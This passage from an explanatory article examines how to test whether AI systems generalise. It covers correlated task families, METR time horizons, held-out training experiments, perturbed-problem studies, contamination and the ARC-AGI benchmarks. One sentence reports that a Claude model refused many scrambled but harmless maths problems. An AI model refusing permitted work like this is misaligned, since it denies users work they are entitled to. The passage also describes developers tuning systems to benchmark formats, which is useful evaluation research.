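The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a model correctly answers 300 legal questions when given the relevant text, and an office wants to use it for work where 10% of requests require finding the text first. The 1% bound covers only questions where the text is supplied. If the model fails every request that requires a search, it will fail at least 10% of the office's requests, and testing it on more questions with the text supplied would not reveal this.

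### Related tasks carry less information

The 3/n bound also assumes the draws are independent. Tasks from the same family are not independent, because a system that can do one can probably do the others.

The loss of information depends on the number of tasks in each family, m, and the correlation between results within a family, r. If r is 0, success at one task gives no information about the others. If r is 1, the system either succeeds at every task in the family or fails at all of them.

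Suppose n tasks fall into families of equal size, and each result has the same variance, v. If the tasks were independent, the variance of their average would be v/n. Within families, each task also shares some of its variation with m − 1 others, and each of these adds r × v. The variance of the average is therefore:

v × (1 + (m − 1)r) / n

The effective number of tasks is the number of independent tasks that would give the same variance:

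n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 200 tasks come from ten families of 20, and results within a family have a correlation of r = 0.5, the effective number of independent tasks is 200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 200 ÷ 10.5, or about 19. If the system succeeds at half the tasks, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for 200 independent tasks. If it succeeds at all 200, the 3/n upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1.5% to roughly 16%. The 16% figure is only a guide, because the formula for the effective number of tasks is based on the variance of an average.

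Writing more tasks for the same ten families hardly helps, because with r = 0.5 the effective number can never exceed 20. Spreading the original 200 tasks over 100 families of two would raise it to about 133. A tester who wants evidence of generality should therefore usually add new families before adding tasks to old ones.

### How METR weights task families

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system is expected to complete with 50% probability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, group similar tasks into families, such as one for creating crossword puzzles of different sizes. They give each task in a large family less weight because performance within families is correlated.

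METR's first suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from 46 families in HCAST, a collection of software and reasoning tasks, and 66 were very short tasks from only five families. The other seven were day-long research engineering tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists this version as current. In a March analysis, METR (2026) says it has about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 79 families.

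METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Suppose a suite has 20 crossword tasks in one family and ten other tasks that each form their own family, and a system solves all the crosswords and nothing else. Its score depends heavily on the weighting:

| Weighting | Weight of each crossword task | Weight of each other task | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 1 | 1 | 67% |
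| METR's square-root rule | 0.22 | 1 | 31% |
| Every family counts equally | 0.05 | 1 | 9% |

Nguyen and Fithian point out that each choice of weights measures something different. Weighting tasks equally estimates success on a randomly chosen task, while weighting families equally estimates success on a task from a randomly chosen family. METR's rule is a compromise between the two. It stops the crosswords from dominating the score, but they still count more than four times as much as a family with one task.

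Weighting cannot provide information about families missing from the suite. The 228 tasks average about 2.9 per family. If every family were that size and the correlation r were 0.5, the 228 tasks would provide as much information as about 117 independent tasks. The value of r is only an illustration, and because family sizes are uneven, the equivalent number would be below 117 if every task counted equally.

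Running the same task again adds even less evidence. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often an AI's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed. This happened for 83% of the AI-task pairs, while a standard model that treats attempts as independent predicted about 60%.

METR estimates its margin of error with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly builds new versions of the results by drawing task families at random from the existing ones, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. The spread of the resulting time horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which families happened to be in the suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes on the larger suite, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

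A small group of tasks can have a large effect on the overall result. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. The drop came almost entirely from five research engineering tasks, on which the model had done especially well.

The bootstrap resamples only the task families METR already has, so its intervals do not reflect how results might change on different kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues list several ways their tasks differ from real work: a computer can score them, they involve no other agents, and single mistakes rarely ruin the result. METR therefore says that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and the time horizons it measures vary greatly between domains.

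Changing the suite also changes what it measures. Using data since 2023, METR found that time horizons doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, though the two estimates used slightly different sets of AI models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of the choice of statistical method.

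### Matching the test to the claim

A tester can avoid some of these problems by stating the target class before choosing any tasks. Reynolds illustrates this with a law firm that wants to use an AI research tool. The firm starts with two kinds of request in Ontario employment law: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employer must give. It writes down which requests qualify, what counts as a defect, and the highest defect rate it will accept (3%).

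The firm then samples 200 real requests of each kind in that class from its files, using only one per client so that a client with many similar requests does not count many times. These files are more recent than the ones it used to develop the tool.

To test a feature that might matter, the firm also has the tool write a second memo for each request, after placing irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of the search results. The correct answer stays the same, so consistently more defects in the second memos would suggest that the irrelevant cases had misled the tool.

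In Reynolds's invented results, one of 200 memos on termination clauses is still defective after lawyers' review under normal conditions, which meets the firm's standard. With the irrelevant cases added, two are defective and the upper bound on the defect rate is 3.11%, so it is unclear whether the tool still meets the standard. For notice periods, 18 memos are defective under normal conditions, which is clearly too many. Neither verdict would hold for "employment law" as a whole, and combining the two kinds of request would give a defect rate of 4.75% and hide the fact that the tool is good enough for one of them.

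Testers should choose what to keep out of development based on the claim being tested. For a claim about new questions of a known type, Reynolds recommends holding out whole question templates, since new questions from an old template may be nearly the same as the old ones. A claim about a new kind of distraction requires holding out that kind entirely, and a claim about another AI system requires testing that system. By the same reasoning, a claim about new task families requires testing on families that nobody used while developing the system.

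Even with these precautions, testers can deliberately vary only the features they think of, and they can rescue a failed claim by narrowing the class of tasks until the system passes. Writing down the class and the pass mark in advance makes this easier to spot, but testers still need tasks to sample from. A law firm can sample from its files of past requests, but someone who wants to claim success on "most office work" first needs a record of what office workers do, and the result will hold only for the kinds of work in that record.

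## Experiments that train on some tasks and test on others

Researchers who train a system themselves can decide in advance what it will never practise. They divide their tasks into two groups, train on one, and test on the other, the held-out tasks. What a good score shows depends on what they held out. With a household robot, they could hold out:

- **Items:** the robot has practised closing a drawer, and the test puts the same drawer somewhere else.
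- **Variants:** the test uses a drawer with a different handle.
- **Whole tasks:** the robot has practised closing drawers and now has to open one.
- **Whole categories:** the robot has only ever pushed and pulled things and now has to fold a shirt.

A robot could pass the first test and fail the other three. Showing transfer would also require comparing the robot with a similar one that did not have the training.

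### Meta-World: new positions or new tasks

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) objected that researchers were testing robots' ability to learn new tasks on very narrow sets of tasks. In one popular test, the "different tasks" were different running directions for a simulated robot. Their benchmark, *Meta-World*, provides 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or inserting a peg, and several ways of dividing them for training and testing.

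In the easiest version, the arm practises one task, such as pushing an object, with 50 random starting and goal positions. The test uses 50 other positions. In the harder versions, it practises 10 or 45 tasks and then gets a little experience with each of five new ones. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of opening a drawer in the test after closing one in training.

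Yu and colleagues tried three learning methods on the harder versions, with these success rates:

| Method | 10 practised tasks | 5 new tasks | 45 practised tasks | 5 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

After practising 10 tasks, RL² was 42 points ahead of MAML on those tasks but only 4 points ahead on the new ones. Success on practised tasks was therefore a poor guide to success on new ones. Five new tasks is a small sample, though. In the 45-task version, PEARL did better on the new tasks than on those it had practised, which suggests that the new ones happened to be easier for it.

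The test tasks were new only in some respects. The arm and its controls stayed the same, and Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that resembled the test tasks.

Researchers still use Meta-World, but sometimes in different ways. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) found the 45-task version so difficult that it used a simplified one, which also scores the practised tasks. *Meta-World+* (2025), a standardized successor, has some sets that test only practised tasks and others that test five new ones. *METTA* (2026) follows a convention of hiding the goal's position from the robot in the one-task version and revealing it in the other two. "Success on Meta-World" can therefore mean finding a new goal, repeating known tasks or learning new ones.

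### FLAN: withholding whole categories

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used a stricter rule for language tasks. They further trained a Google language model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, such as "Please translate this sentence to French", and called the result FLAN.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, including translation, reading comprehension and natural language inference, which means judging whether one statement follows from another. A dataset counted as unseen only if the model's further training had included nothing from its cluster, so the researchers trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. When they tested inference, they also left the paraphrasing cluster out of the training because it was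 too similar.

FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither received worked examples. But the two models differ in more than instruction training, so comparing FLAN with its starting model gives better evidence of transfer. FLAN beat that model on most datasets, but it did so on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks phrased as unfinished sentences, where instructions add little.

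Wei and colleagues also found that average performance on three withheld clusters kept improving as they added training clusters, up to the maximum of seven. But in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the training made performance on withheld clusters worse. Training on the same data without instructions gave much worse results than training with them.

These experiments show that training a large model on some kinds of instruction can improve its performance on other kinds. They do not show that the withheld tasks were new to FLAN, because Wei and colleagues controlled only the later training, and the starting model had already learned from a huge collection of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia articles. Instruction training has since become a standard step in building chatbots, and developers usually include as many kinds of task as they can, which leaves few categories to hold out.

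### Gato: 604 tasks and four held out

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, mostly by having it imitate recordings of specialist systems. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of those tasks.

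Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior authors, wrote on Twitter that reaching human-level AI was now mainly a matter of scale. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed.

The figure of 450 tasks is good evidence of breadth, but it says nothing about new tasks, because Gato had practised all of them. The evidence on new tasks comes mainly from four that Reed and colleagues kept out of training. Gato could not learn these from a demonstration in its input, because its memory was too short to hold a useful one. Reed and colleagues therefore trained a smaller version further on demonstrations of each new task and compared it with networks that had less earlier training or none:

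- **Swinging up a pole on a cart, and a robot assembly task:** earlier training on all the data worked best.
- **Collecting apples in a 3D maze:** earlier training helped, but training on similar mazes alone did about as well as training on everything.
- **Atari boxing:** a network with no earlier training seemed to do best.

Training on a broad range of tasks therefore helped with two of the four tasks. The result was stronger in a test on a real robot. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after further training that included 500 human demonstrations, it stacked blue blocks on green ones in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in one of 200 attempts.

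Gato could thus do hundreds of tasks with one network, but it could do only some new tasks, and only after more training on each. The paper also reports that a small specialist version averaged 96.6% on all 50 Meta-World tasks. That version had trained on all 50, so its result is not comparable to the 30% to 40% that earlier methods achieved on new tasks.

Later work also relied on extra training. *RoboCat* (2023), a robotics follow-up, trained on 240 tasks and learned another 13 from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations each. *Kinetix* (2024) trained an agent on random physics puzzles and then let it practise held-out ones. The agent usually learned these better than one starting from scratch, even when it had failed them before practising, but it learned one puzzle more slowly.

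### Four levels of novelty in small worlds

The most detailed recent study of what "held out" means uses puzzles similar to Sudoku. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained small neural networks to fill in a 6 × 6 grid so that every row and column contains each number from 1 to 6 once. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49, such as "the main diagonal contains only odd numbers" or "each number in row 6 is 3 more than the number above it in row 1" (counting restarts at 1 after 6).

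One group of networks received a symbolic description of the extra rules, a second received two solved puzzles from the same world, and a third received neither. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the network filled in every cell correctly.

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle only | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of known rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
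| A pairing of known rules | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had appeared together | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule whose parts had not all appeared together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The second and third rows differ because a new combination of three rules may contain only pairs that appeared in training. For the third row, Gangloff and Hůla split the pool of rules into two groups and never combined rules from both groups in one training world.

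The last two rows use the same held-out rules, which link the numbers in one column to those in another. In the easier case, the network had practised other rules linking columns. In the harder case, it had practised links between rows but none of this kind between columns. With descriptions, the network scored 79.0% in the easier case and 34.6% in the harder one, although it had never practised the tested rules in either.

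A network given no information about which extra rules apply still solves more than half the puzzles, because the filled-in cells and the basic rules often give enough clues. The 65% score with solved examples in the last row is therefore only 13 points above this baseline.

The descriptions hurt performance in the last row, where the network scored 17.5 points below the one with no information. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network never learns to work out rules from the grid if it always receives a correct description. Blanking the description for half the training puzzles raised the score from 34.6% to 58.8%, which supports their explanation.

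Changes that sound larger were not always harder for the networks. Both kinds of informed network did better on an entirely new rule whose parts had appeared together than on a new pairing of known rules. The rows use different training and test worlds, so small differences between them mean little, but these gaps are 8 and 11 points.

The networks had only about a million parameters, and the study did not test language models, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. The study's main advantage is that Gangloff and Hůla knew exactly what each network had been trained on.

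### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model tries a problem, and training makes the methods that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics suits this well because its answers are easy to check. If the training improves only the model's mathematics, higher scores there are weak evidence that the model is general.

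Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. They then tested both copies on 12 benchmarks, four in each group:

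| Average score | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies of the model improved greatly at mathematics, but imitation training cut the average score on everyday language tasks by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal patterns less, which may be why the model forgot less.

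The average for other reasoning overstates how widely the gains spread. Most of the improvement came from one planning benchmark, on which the starting model scored 10.7, the copy trained by imitation scored 68.6, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.4. Part of this jump may come from learning to format answers as required. Without that benchmark, the average gain is about 1 point for imitation and 10 for reinforcement learning.

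Huan and colleagues also propose a transferability index, the average percentage gain in other areas divided by the gain in mathematics. The index can be misleading when the gain in mathematics is small. A second imitation copy, trained on shorter solutions without extended reasoning, improved so little at mathematics that its index for other reasoning was 742, compared with 80 for the reinforcement copy.

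In more recent experiments, transfer between two domains depended on which one the model was trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one of four domains and tested them in the others. Nine of the 12 pairings improved on the starting model. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the result in mathematics by 4.0 points. These figures are for a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which can be well below the model's actual accuracy.

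*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics, with open-ended tasks, such as chat, where a second model judges the quality of the answers. Training on chat improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training with only an automatic answer checker brought limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever prompts the model practised on.

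The chat result casts some doubt on the idea that a model learns reasoning from mathematics and then applies it elsewhere. If practice at chat produces nearly the same gain in mathematics, much of the gain may come from drawing out abilities the model already had from its original training. The gain would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can learn new skills. The experiment used small models that answered without extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

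### Altering a familiar task

Most researchers cannot retrain a leading commercial model with some tasks left out, but they can take a task the model does well and change it.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the usual rules of 11 tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base. In base 10, 27 + 36 = 63. In base 9, a column carries over when it reaches nine, so 7 + 6 is written as 4 with 1 carried, and 27 + 36 = 64. The method is the same, but someone who has only memorized base-10 sums will get the answer wrong. Other tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a programming language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from one instead of zero.

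"Reasoning or Reciting?" (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. The models also answered much simpler questions, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9, to check that they had understood the change. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, yet it did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. In some cases, including arithmetic, a model's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

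The errors suggest that familiarity mattered. All the models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Wu and colleagues found that the models did better than chance on most altered tasks, and that models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the altered one. They did not conclude that the models lacked the skills. They describe reasoning and reciting as things a model can do together, in varying proportions.

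### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They then produced 50 variants from each template, for 5,000 problems in all.

For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the range of scores on the variants, or above that range. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. The drop was clear for some small models but negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

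Adding an irrelevant detail had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and were copying steps from their training data.

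Chance alone could explain part of their evidence. They found it striking that one model's scores differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of 100 variants. If a model has a steady 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

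Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change between originals and variants in only eight. They also found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

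The other 12 models may still have been affected, because a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a real drop of a few points. The retest also did not cover the effect of adding irrelevant details, so it does not explain the largest drops. But it undermines the claim that small changes to names and numbers expose a general inability to reason.

### How newer models do

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 original problems in several ways. The stronger models handled most changes in wording and format, and irrelevant material made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

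Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used much harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and scrambled the text in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the words, wrote the problem in a zigzag, or mixed it with another problem letter by letter. They told the model how to undo each change. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well overall, but average accuracy fell by up to 54% for models with downloadable weights. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus refused to answer many of the scrambled problems, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

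Other changes still lower models' scores. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gave models databases with altered facts and asked questions that required using the database instead of general knowledge. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with true and altered facts when it only had to look up one entry. With altered facts, it scored 10 points lower on questions that combined information from several tables and 19 points lower on the hardest ones. Stronger models did better but still scored lower with altered facts than with true ones.

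*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found larger drops in two small models trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in one and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the other when the problems stated rules that contradicted common knowledge. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists olympiad problems on which changes such as new names, typos or irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of leading models. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures still happen but not how often.

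Overall, the best models of 2026 handle changes of wording and layout far better than those of 2023 and 2024. They still have more trouble following rules or facts that conflict with what they learned, especially over several steps.

### What a drop in performance shows

A drop in accuracy on altered problems can show that a model relies partly on the familiar form of a task, but it does not show that the model lacks the skill. A model that solves 90% of ordinary problems and 70% of altered ones still needs some method that works on that 70%.

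A model that reasons equally well on both versions could still score lower on the variants if it has memorized some of the original answers. Suppose a model can work out 80% of the problems in a set and has also memorized the answers to a random quarter of the originals. It scores 25% + 0.75 × 80% = 85% on the originals and 80% on fresh variants. The original score therefore overstates the model's ability to solve such problems by five points.

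The altered version may also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 requires an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. A musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

A common reply to these experiments is that people also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task. Few people could add in base 9 as quickly and accurately as in base 10, and a pupil might subtract the small kiwis because school problems rarely contain useless numbers. If people's scores fall too, a drop in a system's score cannot by itself prove that the system lacks general reasoning.

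Wu and colleagues answer that people may do worse when short of time but can probably manage the new version if they have time to think and check. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test people on the same tasks. Golikov and colleagues likewise say that a person with pen and paper could easily unscramble their problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends giving people the problems that models fail, which would also show whether some of them are ambiguous.

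The mistake in the kiwi example is harder to excuse as a reasonable misunderstanding. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed some models eight problems that included an irrelevant detail, with solutions that left it out, and the two models whose results they describe did no better. Most people would probably have seen the pattern. But the experiment used small models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

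### Why it is hard to verify that a task was held out

Contamination means that test material has got into a model's training data. Gangloff and Hůla could rule it out because they generated every training puzzle themselves. Researchers can rarely rule it out for a model trained on much of the public internet.

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Even with full access, a search for a question's exact wording would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a forum post that explains the same trick with different numbers. Someone would have to decide how similar a training text can be to a task before the task no longer counts as new. Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty requires the same threshold.

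Altered tasks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Wu and colleagues point out that base-9 addition is not a new idea and that some of the altered tasks may have been in the training data of the models they tested. If so, the gap on unfamiliar versions could be larger than the one they measured. Published tests also become less useful over time. Mirzadeh and colleagues released their templates and problems in 2024, so a later model that does well on them may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* therefore recommends generating variants that have never been public.

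Different changes protect against different kinds of memorization. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers, so a memorized answer will usually be wrong. Golikov and colleagues scrambled competition problems that were public by 2025 and left the answers unchanged, so a model could unscramble a problem, recognize it and recall the answer. GPT-5.4's success is therefore good evidence that it can follow unusual instructions for reading a text, but weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar mathematics.

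Possible contamination makes a success weaker evidence of skill, because the success may come from memory. A failure on a task that was probably in the model's training data is, if anything, stronger evidence of a weakness.

A model cannot recall the exact answers to freshly written problems, but it may have been trained on thousands of problems of the same type. Success on the new problems therefore supports only the claim that the model can solve new problems of a familiar type.

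## Tests made of puzzles and games nobody has seen

Someone who cannot inspect a model's training data can still write new tasks and keep them secret. ARC-AGI, the series that Chollet started with his puzzle test in 2019, is the longest-running attempt to test novelty this way. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop founded, now runs it. AI systems have scored above 95% on all three versions, so people now dispute what such scores show.

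### Versions 1 and 2

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with blue, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets the first grid of a new pair and has two attempts to produce the second. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle has a different rule and that solving one takes only the kind of knowledge children typically have by the age of four, such as simple counting and the idea of an object. Memorized answers are therefore useless, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning.

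Language models did badly on version 1 for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He also said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the test puzzles had new rules but a format it had been trained on.

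A system does not need to be general to do fairly well on version 1. Chollet and Knoop's report describes a network with 7 million parameters, built for this kind of puzzle, that solved 45% of it. A smaller network, with 76,000 parameters, solved 20%, starting from random settings for each puzzle and learning from that puzzle alone. Both scored higher than GPT-4o, which could do thousands of things that they could not.

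Version 2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several steps, which take people about 300 seconds to work out, compared with 30 for version 1. The best entry in that year's public competition solved 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

### The colour code

Part of that rise may have come from familiarity with the format. ARC-AGI stores each colour as a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers but didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC-AGI's code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model's training.

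This is good evidence that Gemini 3 recognized the format, but weak evidence of deliberate preparation, because the public puzzles had been online since 2019 and a model trained on web pages could have picked up the code from them. It also does not suggest that the model had seen the secret puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think familiarity helped models solve the test, but say they cannot measure how much it helped or determine whether developers intended it.

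*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could prepare a model for the test without seeing any of the secret puzzles. The developer has the model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, any new puzzle is likely to resemble something the model has practised, so the secret puzzles are much less new to it even though they are still unpublished.

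### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. In one public game, the player must discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Each game has several levels, beginning with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", and tried to avoid similarities to existing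 games.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and share few of their rules. Version 2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The change is meant to stop developers from using the public games as a guide to the secret ones.

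To test a commercial model on the semi-private set, ARC Prize has to send the game's frames to the company's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk of leaks.

### How different two games have to be

The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike.

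Suppose two games each need a program of 200 lines, and they count as too alike if a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both. If their solutions have 150 lines in common, the combined program needs 150 + 50 + 50 = 250 lines, so the games count as different enough even though three quarters of each solution is shared.

The check is therefore lenient. A program that solves both games cannot be shorter than the shortest program for either one. If the separate solutions are already as short as possible, a pair fails only when a single program solves both games and is no longer than either solution. The check detects near-copies, but it does not measure how far a game is from a model's training data. ARC Prize relied on its designers' judgement for that.

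### The score

An AI system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 earns (10 ÷ 20)² = 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. An AI that takes fewer actions than the human figure can earn slightly more than full marks on a level, but the extra can only offset lower scores on other levels of the same game. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15, so a player who matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

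To save money, ARC Prize stops a run when the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level. If a human needs 10 actions, the system that needs 100 would be stopped after 50 and earn nothing. Any completed level therefore earns at least about 4%. A total of 0.5% means that a system completed at most an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily, so it cannot have solved most games slowly.

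The human figure comes from tests of 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. The human figure for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

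The score also counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which is close to part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not how much computing power it uses.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes two ways a system could earn a misleading score. One is task-specific overfitting, in which developers prepare the system for the same games it will be tested on. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. ARC Prize therefore excludes public games from official scores.

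In domain-specific overfitting, developers prepare the system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. They might train it on thousands of computer-generated lookalikes, or give it a harness with strategies for such games. The system could then do well on secret games without getting better at anything else. ARC Prize wants its official scores to reflect developer-aware generalization, so it tries to discount this kind of preparation too.

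ARC Prize came to distrust harnesses because of an experiment it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without that harness.

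ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids and use the controls well enough, since the right harness made such a difference. This is convincing. It also concluded that harness performance on known games does not carry over to unknown ones, but the example supports this less clearly. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had been given. If the Duke team had never seen it, then the harness did carry over to one new game, though not to another.

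### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the four leading models tested scored between 0.10% (Grok 4.20) and 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6). Two slightly newer models did not beat the top score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

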